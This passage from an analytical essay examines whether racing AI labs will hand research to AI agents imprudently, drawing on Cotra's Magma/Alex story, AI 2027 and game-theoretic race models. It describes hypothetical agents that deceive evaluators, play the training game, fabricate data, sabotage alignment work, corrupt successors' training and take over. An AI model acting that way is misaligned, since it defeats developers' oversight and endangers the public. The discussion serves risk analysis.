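# Competitive Pressure and the Delegation of AI Research to AI Agents

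## What it means to hand AI research to AI agents

The labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that develop the most capable AI models increasingly use those models to help build the next ones. The models work as AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. A lab delegates AI research when it gives agents work, review or decisions that its staff handled before. Agents already do much of the work at some labs. Researchers disagree about how much labs will delegate, and about whether competition will lead them to give agents more autonomy than is safe.

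### One cycle of AI research

Much AI research consists of small trials whose results guide a large and expensive one. Leading labs publish little about how they run these trials. The ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026) is a technical report from two Chinese research institutes on a language model with about 7 billion parameters. It describes one such trial in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

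The team wanted a model that could handle very long texts with little computation. Much of the computation goes into attention, the mechanism that relates each word to the words before it. Full attention covers the whole text. Sliding-window attention takes less computation because it covers only the most recent stretch, 128 tokens in the final design (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The team therefore needed to find out how many of the model's layers could use sliding-window attention before quality suffered.

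Answering the question required code for six versions of the model, three of which mixed windowed and full layers in ratios of 1:1, 3:1 and 5:1. Each version trained on 10 billion tokens using eight H100 chips, which takes about a day and a half at the speed of the fastest version. The team then compared speed and loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The 5:1 version was the fastest and matched full attention with a loss of 1.93. The 3:1 version reached 1.92 but ran slightly slower.

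Someone still has to decide from those numbers whether lowering the loss by a hundredth of a point is worth the lost speed. In a further test, the speed advantage of 5:1 over full attention grew from 1.13 times on short texts to 3.94 times on the longest ones, and the team chose 5:1. It then trained the real model on about 4.8 trillion tokens, nearly 480 times as much text as each trial had used, so a mistake in interpreting the small trials would have wasted far more computation in the full run.

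An agent can take over any step of this cycle. If it writes the six versions, the researcher describes the comparison and may or may not read the code afterwards. If it also runs them, it can restart crashed jobs overnight, and the researcher learns only about the problems the agent reports. Reading the results is riskier to delegate, because an agent that summarizes thousands of measurements in a paragraph also chooses the evidence the researcher will judge by. If the agent picks the question, the researcher doesn't see the alternatives it rejected. An agent with authority to launch the full run can commit the lab's chips based on its own conclusion.

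Agents handle some of these steps better than others. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates the tasks of research engineers (implementing experiments, watching runs, fixing bugs) from those of research scientists (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting surprises, dividing up computing power). The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering was easier to automate than generating ideas. Two years later, nine core contributors to *ZGCM-1* gave their agents higher autonomy ratings for experimentation, monitoring and deployment than for designing architectures and learning algorithms, which still relied on human judgment. These ratings are weak evidence because they come from nine people judging a system they built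 themselves, but they agree with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's Claude models can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment while still lagging well behind them in choosing goals.

The line between the two kinds of task is moving, however. Anthropic also describes a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another. They succeeded on the trial, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the question of what to scale up remained unanswered. The project also had a clear numerical score, which many research questions lack.

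### Work, review and decisions

A lab can let agents write all its code while its staff still read every line and make every decision. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues therefore divide delegation into three components in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). They write for Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

The first component is execution, which means writing research code, generating and filtering training data, or scoring a model's answers to provide the reward signal for its training. The second is review, in which agents check other agents' plans and output for quality and monitor their activity for harmful behaviour. The third is decision-making, which consists of direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting means choosing research questions and the experiments to answer them. Authorization means approving steps whose effects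 would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong, such as starting a costly training run, deploying a model inside the company or to the public, or relaxing the oversight of other agents.

In the attention example, running the six trials is work, and checking their code is review. Choosing to study attention sets a direction, and approving the 4.8-trillion-token run is authorization. Pistillo and colleagues define the handoff as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do all of this without people. Authority is a separate condition because a lab can have an agent that is able to approve a training run and still not allow it to.

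A manager who signs whatever an agent recommends has delegated the decision in practice, even if company rules give the manager formal authority over it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. One trial cannot establish how senior staff behave when a large training run is at stake, but it is a good reason to ask how a person came to approve a decision before counting the approval as human control.

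### The automation levels

A finer scale measures how much of a single task an agent handles. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, proposes one in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty AI research tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) names Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Pistillo and colleagues write the ratings as automation levels, AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column below illustrates each level by applying it to the attention comparison.

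| Level | Role of the AI | The attention comparison at this level |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Researchers plan, code, run and interpret all six trials themselves. |
| AL1 | Marginal | A researcher asks a chatbot how an earlier model arranged its layers, then works as before. |
| AL2 | Assists | The researcher writes the code faster with AI suggestions, drives every step and reviews everything. |
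| AL3 | Collaborates | An agent codes and runs the six versions. The researcher specifies each one, makes the calls along the way and fits the pieces together. |
| AL4 | Leads | The researcher asks for a cheaper attention design of equal quality. The agent picks the versions, tests them and recommends 5:1. The researcher supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. |
| AL5 | Autonomous | An agent runs the whole comparison and puts the winning design into the next model, with little or no human involvement. |

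The move from AL3 to AL4 changes what the researcher knows. At AL3, a person still makes the many small choices within a task, such as which versions to try and which odd results to rerun. At AL4, the agent makes most of these choices and the person judges the product. Agents therefore take over some decisions before any lab announces that they may.

Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are quite subjective, and that future systems might make progress in ways that a list of today's human tasks would miss. A company-wide average can also hide differences between lines of research. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people might stay involved in most of a lab's work while agents lead every task in one line of research, which would already form a nearly closed loop.

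The automation levels also don't cover what an agent works on or what it can access. An agent that makes code run faster on a chip and one that redesigns how the next model learns could both work at AL4, but the second could do far more damage, especially if it can start experiments and use computing power without asking. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want labs to disclose agents' permissions alongside automation levels.

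### Why the amount delegated bears on loss of control

Many accounts of how people could lose control of AI begin with a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. The system then needs a way to gain influence. An agent doing AI research may not need to break in anywhere, because its developer has already given it access to the code, chips for experiments and an ongoing assignment to change the next model.

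Pistillo and colleagues describe how this could reinforce itself in what they call a misalignment cycle. The cycle starts with a lab that cannot tell a misaligned agent from an aligned one. Some evidence supports this premise. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. If the lab has a misaligned agent work on its successor, the agent could corrupt the training data, or the reward model that scores answers during training, so that the successor takes on similar goals. It could also sabotage the successor's tests, so that the lab unknowingly gives the successor the same job. Each generation would be more capable than the last. The cycle does not require recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build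 more capable successors by themselves. An agent with a large enough part in the work could start it while people remain involved.

The checks that an agent trying to sabotage research would have to get past depend on how much the lab has delegated. If agents only do the work, a human reviews it. If agents also do the reviewing, the check is another AI system, which may share the first one's blind spots. An agent that sets research directions may not need to hide anything in the code. It could steer research toward architectures that are hard to monitor and justify the choice on grounds of speed. If its recommendation were based on a difference of a hundredth of a point of loss, it would look much the same whether or not the agent had another motive.

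Delegated review can strengthen oversight too. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes to its code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai service. The engineers who wrote that code had missed them. But those bugs were accidents, so the result is weaker evidence that the reviewer would catch problems an agent deliberately tried to hide.

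The misalignment cycle is hypothetical, and several of its steps might not happen. Participants in the workshop reported by Toner and colleagues differed widely on how likely the extreme outcomes are, and the report describes the risk from misaligned agents as the more speculative one. Still, they broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration of AI research is possible and warrants preparation now. They also affirmed two concerns that apply even if every agent is well behaved: automation tends to reduce how much people understand of the research, and faster progress leaves them less time to respond to its results.

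### The prudent level, and three claims about it

A lab delegates too much when it gives AI agents more autonomy than is prudent, meaning more than it would give them if it bore the whole expected cost of failure, including the cost to others. Suppose, with invented figures, that letting an agent approve its own experiments is worth $10 million to a lab but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost the lab $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The lab's own expected loss is $1 million, so it expects to profit from letting the agent do this. If it had to bear the total expected loss of $21 million, it would refuse.

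Nobody can confidently estimate these numbers for real agents, least of all the size of a catastrophe. The definition is still useful because it ties prudence to how agents perform. If agents become more reliable or monitoring improves, the prudent level rises. A lab at AL4 may be acting prudently while a lab at AL3 is acting recklessly, depending on what their agents can access and how often they fail.

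Discussions of delegation often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that labs will delegate much of their research, which automation levels and permissions can show directly. The second is that they will delegate too much, which requires some estimate of how often agents fail and who bears the harm when they do. The third is that competition will be the reason. Competitive pressure is the loss a lab expects if it moves more slowly than its rivals, so supporting this claim requires evidence that the same lab would have granted less autonomy if its rivals had been further behind or moving more slowly.

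Each of these can be true without the next. A lab might prudently delegate a great deal because its agents are good. The lab in the invented example has no rivals but still delegates too much, because it doesn't count other people's losses. A lab could also delegate too much because it is overconfident in its agents. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressures to drive developers to automate as fast as they can, even if the developers dislike the consequences. They are predicting both how much developers will automate and why, and a rising level of automation would confirm only the first part.

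Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and others who study the risks of advanced AI argue that labs racing one another will give agents more autonomy than is prudent. A second position is that organizations adopt new technology slowly, so even labs will delegate less, and later, than the technology allows. A third is that delegating to unreliable agents does a lab more harm than good, so labs will hold back out of self-interest.

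## The argument that racing laboratories will delegate too much

The argument is spread across several texts, none of which contains all of it. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, gave an early version in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She added to it in an interview recorded in October 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors make a similar argument through a story about a fictional company, with dates for the events. Pistillo and colleagues make their version of the argument without a fictional scenario.

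Together, these texts supply six premises and a conclusion.

1. Labs race. Each tries to build the most capable AI it can and does not stop while a rival could overtake it. Cotra assumes this for the sake of argument, and *AI 2027* makes it part of the plot.
2. AI agents become able to do most AI research, and a lab that uses them advances faster. Both texts contain this premise.
3. People cannot check research as fast as agents produce it, so every check that people keep slows the lab down. This comes from Cotra's interview and from Pistillo and colleagues.
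4. A lab in a close race gives up the checks rather than the time. Pistillo and colleagues claim this, and *AI 2027* shows it happening.
5. Training rewards work that looks good to people, so it can produce misaligned agents that pass every test. Cotra argues for this at length.
6. When the signs of misalignment fall short of proof, a racing lab carries on. Cotra thinks this plausible, and *AI 2027* has a committee do it.

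Conclusion: racing labs will give AI agents more autonomy than is prudent.

Premises 1 to 4 explain why a lab would delegate a great deal of its research. That could still be prudent if its agents were reliable, so the argument needs premises 5 and 6 to conclude that the lab would delegate too much.

### Cotra's fictional lab

Cotra argues that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions hold. The first, which she calls racing forward, is that AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity. The second is that training with human feedback on diverse tasks will scale far enough to produce a model that can do science by itself. The third, which she calls a naive safety effort, is that companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day but take only the most obvious precautions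 against a takeover.

She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer, and then to earn rewards on tasks such as writing software, solving mathematical puzzles and giving business advice. Some rewards come from automatic scores, but many come from people who judge whether Alex did well.

People can reward only what they notice and believe. Alex scores higher if it agrees with an evaluator's factual mistakes instead of telling the truth, or if it makes mediocre work look impressive. Cotra expects a capable model to understand its situation well enough to exploit this, a strategy she calls "playing the training game". The model makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible and disregards its trainers' intentions wherever following them would reduce its reward. When Magma's researchers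 catch a deception, they penalize it and train the model again. That removes the deceptions they know how to find, and it favours a model that avoids only those.

Magma then uses hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to research chips, robots and AI training software. The copies think many times faster than people. Much of their work also makes them more numerous or more capable, since better chips run more copies, profits buy more chips, and machine learning research improves Alex itself. Cotra compares the staff who check on the data centre to someone from 1700 watching a speeded-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex on crude measures, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off. Eventually, she argues, Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by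 earning them.

Magma delegates its research work to Alex, and Alex ends up setting the direction of the research too. Nobody at the company decides this should happen. It happens because the staff can no longer tell a good choice from a bad one.

Cotra writes that she adopted the assumptions about racing and safety as a starting point for discussion, and that the story is very unlikely to happen in exactly this form. She does not claim that real labs behave like Magma, but she does see pressure in that direction. If enormously powerful AI is possible, she expects someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race for it, and everyone else to feel at least some pressure to develop it first.

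Her racing assumption is also about how powerful a model the company builds, rather than how much it delegates. A company could build the most powerful model and still let it do very little without approval. Magma lets Alex work freely because Alex's research helps Magma's profits, and it would have that motive even without rivals. The essay therefore supports the premise about undetected misalignment much better than the premise that a close race makes labs drop their checks.

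Cotra gives a reason to expect that labs would ignore warning signs. If researchers found bad behaviour in their models, trained it away, and saw less of it every year, the models could be safe or could have learned to anticipate the tests. Both sides of the debate could cite the same record for years. Meanwhile, the models would be helping to cure diseases and make money, and whoever pulled ahead could gain a drastic economic or military advantage. Under those conditions, she thinks, it might take unmistakable evidence of danger to keep a company from deploying the models, and that evidence might never come.

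### People as the slow step

By the time of her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra could cite safety plans published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which AI does more and more of the safety work as it improves. Under such plans, a lab delegates part of the checking along with the research. She said that checking everything the AI systems produce would slow progress, but that without those checks the lab would have handed the systems the power to take over.

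Cotra also said a lab could escape this dilemma by combining methods for aligning models, controlling them and reading their internal workings until it felt good about relying on the models' output. She called working out how to do this a crucial step. The dilemma therefore lasts only as long as those methods fall short. It also doesn't determine what a lab will choose, since a lab with no rivals would face the same choice and could accept slower progress.

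Pistillo and colleagues claim that labs will move toward more delegation. In their account, people become the bottleneck as agents speed up the work around them, and labs remove people from the process step by step. Each removal can look sensible by itself. If agents cut a week of coding to an afternoon, two days of human review become most of the wait, and the obvious way to save more time is to give the review to another agent. A manager's approval may then be the slowest step left. A lab could get most of the way to a complete handoff without ever discussing whether it wanted one.

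This version of the argument doesn't depend on a dramatic takeover, so it is easier to believe and to test. A lab could measure how long its experiments wait for a person. But the claim that competition causes labs to delegate more needs separate support. Any company would like faster research, because researchers are expensive and so are chips that sit idle until someone approves a job. The argument has to show that competition leads labs to delegate more than they would for efficiency alone.

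Labs could also deal with a slow reviewer by hiring more reviewers, checking a sample of the work, or saving human attention for the steps that are hard to reverse. The argument that labs will delegate too much holds only if these options fail or labs choose not to use them.

### What OpenBrain hands over

*AI 2027* describes the same process at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose main foreign rival is the Chinese company DeepCent. OpenBrain focuses on models that are good at AI research because the more of the research cycle it automates, the faster it can go. The speed-ups below are relative to the algorithmic progress OpenBrain would make without AI.

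| Model and date in the story | What OpenBrain delegates | What people still do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, early 2026 | Well-specified coding tasks | Split the work into small pieces and manage the agent closely | 1.5 times, later 2 |
| Agent-2, January 2027 | Research engineering and the production of training data | Manage a team of agents each | 3 times |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | All coding, then most research, with a growing role in advice on strategy | Manage teams, give high-level feedback and choose directions | 4 times, 10 by June |
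| Agent-4, September 2027 | The research itself, much of the company's daily operation and its cybersecurity | Try to keep up | About 50 times |

The agents' judgment develops more slowly than their engineering skill. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but it chooses what to study only as well as an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples because other bottlenecks remain. In June, removing the people would still halve the pace of research. By September a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies.

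Oversight moves to the agents in the same order. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to help supervise it. Agent-3 later reads every line of code that Agent-4 writes, although Agent-4 is much smarter and reasons in a form that neither people nor Agent-3 can follow.

Formal authority changes far less than actual control. In the *AI 2027* ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, Agent-5 runs nearly everything by mid-2028 but still needs permission for high-level decisions. The company and government authorities almost always accept its recommendations, like a manager who signs whatever an agent recommends.

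OpenBrain's lead over its nearest rival changes during the story. At the start, other companies are three to nine months behind, and in mid-2026 DeepCent trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and by August DeepCent is two months behind. The American competitors are further behind. In July they release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, and they lobby for regulation to slow OpenBrain down. When OpenBrain faces its critical decision, the pressure therefore comes far more from China than from other American labs.

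### The warning signs and the two votes

In the *AI 2027* scenario, before anyone suspects a plot, Agent-3 is already covering up evidence of failure in April and, before its honesty training, sometimes fabricating data. These incidents become less frequent during training, but the safety team cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. The company generally expects the sceptics to prove their case.

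In September, Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, but it could help if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Separately, tools that read the model's internal activity detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover that its assignment doesn't explain, though these tools also raise false alarms. The safety team asks to freeze Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 while it investigates. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

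*AI 2027*'s own short summary orders events differently. In the summary, researchers discover before the decision that their AI has lied to them about interpretability research, the study of how models work inside. In the full text, they establish this only after OpenBrain has slowed down. The full text is the harder test of premise 6, because the people in charge have to act on weaker evidence.

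In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo in October, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee with company leaders. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the copies' shared memory, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches isolated copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and then shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, but people can generally understand Safer-1's reasoning.

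If two of the ten committee members in AI 2027 switched sides, the vote in one ending would match the vote in the other. DeepCent is equally close in both endings, and AI 2027 attributes the decision to slow down to public pressure and the committee's own fear of misalignment. So even in the story, having a rival two months behind does not determine how much autonomy the agents get.

The race ending also includes a motive other than competitive pressure. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. A treaty that both sides kept would remove most of that pressure. OpenBrain's leaders turn it down, asking the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The summary adds that the people making the earlier decision would lose a lot of power if they slowed down. AI 2027 concludes that an international race will lead to cutting corners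 on safety. Its plot suggests that fear of losing starts the process and that ambition can keep it going after the fear has eased.

In the other ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain slows down and spends October training a weaker model while DeepCent rushes ahead. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the US government powers over private industry, to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the top five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The ending suggests that one careful company would be unlikely to keep its lead without help.

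### How the forecast has held up

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have been revised repeatedly. When it was published in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median estimates were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 they pushed the median for that milestone back by a year and a half. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki, 2026), reports that their December 2025 model gave representative dates of May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on reporting in The Guardian, reports that Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario.

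In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, shortened its timelines again after METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, reported from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He presents this as a disagreement with the project, which implies that its own figure is 50% or higher.

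A forecast that moves years later and then back again within twenty months cannot support precise dates. The changes weaken the argument about delegation less, since it could play out in 2027 or in 2034. But they don't confirm it either, because they concern what AI will be able to do and when, and don't test the scenario's claims about what a company will let its agents do.

The AI Futures Project's original scenario had one company far ahead in the United States, but at the start of 2026 the project saw several contending for the lead. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind it going into 2027. If labs do drop their checks when rivals are close, this revision strengthens the argument, because a one-month lead leaves very little time to investigate a warning sign.

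### Whether a story is evidence

HotNews.ro also reports that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction. His criticism has some merit, because each added detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true as written. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%.

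*AI 2027* acknowledges that it depicts one of many possible futures and calls its own task impossible. It defends the attempt by comparison with the US military, which games out a war over Taiwan although nobody can predict how one would go. It says that writing down the whole sequence revealed previously missed questions and connections, and that concrete predictions let others judge years later who was right. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people.

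They also cite Kokotajlo's record. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a similar scenario that anticipated models reasoning in written steps, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports. Scott Alexander (2025), a co-author, lists several of its misses in *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo dated the export controls to mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and he expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not appear. His record is a good reason to take his view of technical trends seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust his view of how a company's leaders would vote on an ambiguous memo, since none of his correct predictions involved such a decision.

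This is a fair defence of writing scenarios, but the plot is still not data. The authors chose what evidence reaches the committee and how it votes, so the 6–4 result reflects their judgment of what is plausible. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then added a more hopeful branch.

Cotra's more direct answer is that making her story more realistic would change its broad conclusion only if it changed one of her three assumptions. A critic who accepts this can ignore Magma and Alex and argue only about the assumptions.

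### Which premises have support outside the stories

According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they can't safely slow on their own, and they are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. This testimony supports the idea that labs are racing and feel pressure, but it fits less well with the idea that they race without noticing the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Executives also have a reason to blame their rivals for risks that they themselves choose to run.

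AI agents already carry out well-specified experiments at some labs, as Anthropic reports, while people still choose most of the goals. The Agent-4 stage, where people contribute almost nothing, is still a forecast.

The claim that human checks slow a lab down is also empirical, and *AI 2027* complicates it. By September 2027, OpenBrain's main limit is computing power for experiments. If an experiment would have to wait a week for chips anyway, a person can spend that week reviewing it without delaying it. Human checks slow research only where they take longer than everything else the research is waiting for, so the delay will differ between a small code change and a large training run.

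The evidence for undetected misalignment is mixed. Standard tests have missed models that were deliberately made misaligned, so a lab can't rely on them to show that its agents are safe. But these failures don't establish that agents in use have hidden goals, and the inference from flattering an evaluator to plotting a takeover still rests on theoretical argument.

The claim that a racing lab will continue despite ambiguous warnings comes mainly from the stories. Tabletop exercises provide some evidence, but a player who votes to continue loses nothing if the AI turns out to be misaligned. Real incidents at labs would be better evidence, particularly those in which leaders had to choose between investigating a warning and keeping up with a rival.

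The remaining premise, premise 4, is that a lab in a close race will drop its checks rather than lose time. The whole causal claim depends on this premise, yet it has the least support. Pistillo and colleagues assert that competition pushes labs in this direction, and *AI 2027* depicts one company going that way in one ending and turning back in the other. A lab that delegates too much also risks its own models, money and reputation. The argument needs an explanation of why a rival's progress would make that risk worth taking, and how close the rival would have to be.

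## How competition could push a laboratory past the prudent level

Competition could make it worthwhile for a lab to drop its checks, despite the risk to itself, if removing people speeds research up a great deal and speed decides who wins something valuable. Two small calculations with invented numbers illustrate how these conditions work together, but they don't measure how strong the incentive is.

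### What the last human steps cost

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering for how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. Pistillo and colleagues apply it to AI research. If people do a share h of a research cycle and agents do the rest k times as fast as people would, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

Take a cycle that would last ten days if people did everything, and agents that work ten times as fast as people.

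| Share left to people | Days people take | Days agents take | Length of the cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 days | 1.8 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 days | 3.6 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 days | 6.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 day | 10 |

Each day of human work that the lab hands over to AI agents shortens the research cycle by nine-tenths of a day. This saving increases speed more when the cycle is already short. Handing over the first half of the work raises the speed from 1 to 1.8, while handing over the last twentieth raises it from 6.9 to 10. If the lab hands over routine work first, that last twentieth consists of reading results and approving the next step, so the steps that slow the lab most are the ones its oversight depends on.

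Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude sessions at the company spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Eliminating that wait would make each session five times as fast, but research might not speed up as much, because one person can run many sessions at once and lose little when some sit idle.

The formula also assumes that agents can speed up everything people hand over, but they can't speed up a training run that needs a fixed amount of computation. Suppose such runs take up five of the original ten days. A lab that leaves two days to people then works 1.37 times as fast as before, and a lab that hands over those two days as well works 1.82 times as fast. Handing over the last two days therefore increases a lab's speed by a third, whereas in the table it almost triples it.

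### Two labs and one prize

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, such as a lasting lead in AI. A cautious lab leaves a fifth of its research cycle to people and works at a speed of 3.57. A lab that delegates fully works at 10. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of the two labs' combined speed. Each lab that delegates fully adds an independent 10% chance of a disaster, in which each lab loses an amount L, whoever caused it and whoever wins.

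With L at 100, two cautious labs can each expect 50. If only one delegates, its chance of winning rises to 73.7%, and it can expect 63.7 after subtracting an expected loss of 10 from a disaster. Its rival has a 26.3% chance of winning and the same expected loss, so it can expect 16.3. If both delegate, their chances of winning are equal again, but the chance of a disaster is 19% and each can expect 31.

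| | Rival stays cautious | Rival delegates fully |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab stays cautious** | Lab 50, rival 50 | Lab 16.3, rival 63.7 |
| **Lab delegates fully** | Lab 63.7, rival 16.3 | Lab 31, rival 31 |

A lab does better by delegating whether its rival is cautious (63.7 versus 50) or also delegates (31 versus 16.3). Both labs therefore delegate and end up worse off than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

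Whether a lab gains by delegating depends on L, its loss if a disaster occurs. Delegating adds 23.7 to the lab's expected winnings whatever its rival does. If the rival is cautious, delegating also adds ten percentage points of disaster risk, so the lab gains on balance when a tenth of L is less than 23.7, or L is below about 237. If the rival delegates, the added risk is only nine points, because the rival's agents would cause a disaster one time in ten anyway, and the lab gains on balance when L is below about 263.

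So each lab delegates whatever the other does if L is below 237, and stays cautious whatever the other does if L is above 263. Between those values, each lab does best by matching its rival. At L = 250, two cautious labs can expect 50 each and two delegating labs only 2.5 each, but neither delegating lab would gain by turning cautious alone.

A lab with no rival wins the prize of 100 at either speed. Delegating would only give it a share of the disaster risk, so it stays cautious however small L is. Competition causes all the delegation in this game, but only because the prize is worth the same whenever it arrives. If speed alone were worth 30 to a lab, it would delegate at L = 100 even without a rival. The game shows that competition can be enough to make a lab delegate, but not how much the lab would delegate without competition.

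A lab that delegates in this game does not necessarily exceed the prudent level either. When L is 100 and the rival is cautious, the lab gains 23.7 by delegating and creates an expected loss of 20 for the two labs together, so it would delegate even if it had to bear the other lab's loss as well as its own. If a disaster also causes outsiders a loss of 1,000, the total expected loss rises to 120, about five times the gain, and delegating is no longer prudent.

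### How close the rival has to be

The pressure on a lab to delegate depends on how fast its rival works. Delegating is worth most, about 25 in expected winnings, when the rival's speed is around 6, between the lab's own cautious and delegating speeds. It is worth 12.8 against a rival that uses no agents and works at a speed of 1, and 5.6 against one that works at 100. Delegating is worth less when the labs' speeds are far apart because the faster lab will probably win either way. These figures concern speed only, and a head start of several months would also affect the choice.

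Slow training runs greatly weaken the incentive to delegate. When computation makes up half the cycle, the speeds are 1.37 and 1.82, so delegating adds only 7 to expected winnings, and at L = 100 both labs stay cautious. The game leaves out agents' ordinary errors, which would reduce the gain further.

A race decided by a small advantage has the opposite effect. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that such races between states are usually more dangerous. The same is true in the two-lab game. If the chance of winning depends on the square of each lab's speed, delegating adds 38.7, and a lab facing a cautious rival will delegate as long as L is below about 387.

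A larger prize also increases the pressure. Pistillo and colleagues argue that labs lose the most by holding back when an early lead could become permanent, and doubling the prize in the game doubles both thresholds. But what makes the prize larger may also make the disaster worse. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this point about governments in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that an AI powerful enough to defeat a rival superpower's military would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. If L grows in proportion to the prize, the labs' choices stay the same.

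### Races with many teams and degrees of caution

Real labs choose among many degrees of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for any number of teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

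A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is one where teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. Against that, the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

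s = μ/(en),

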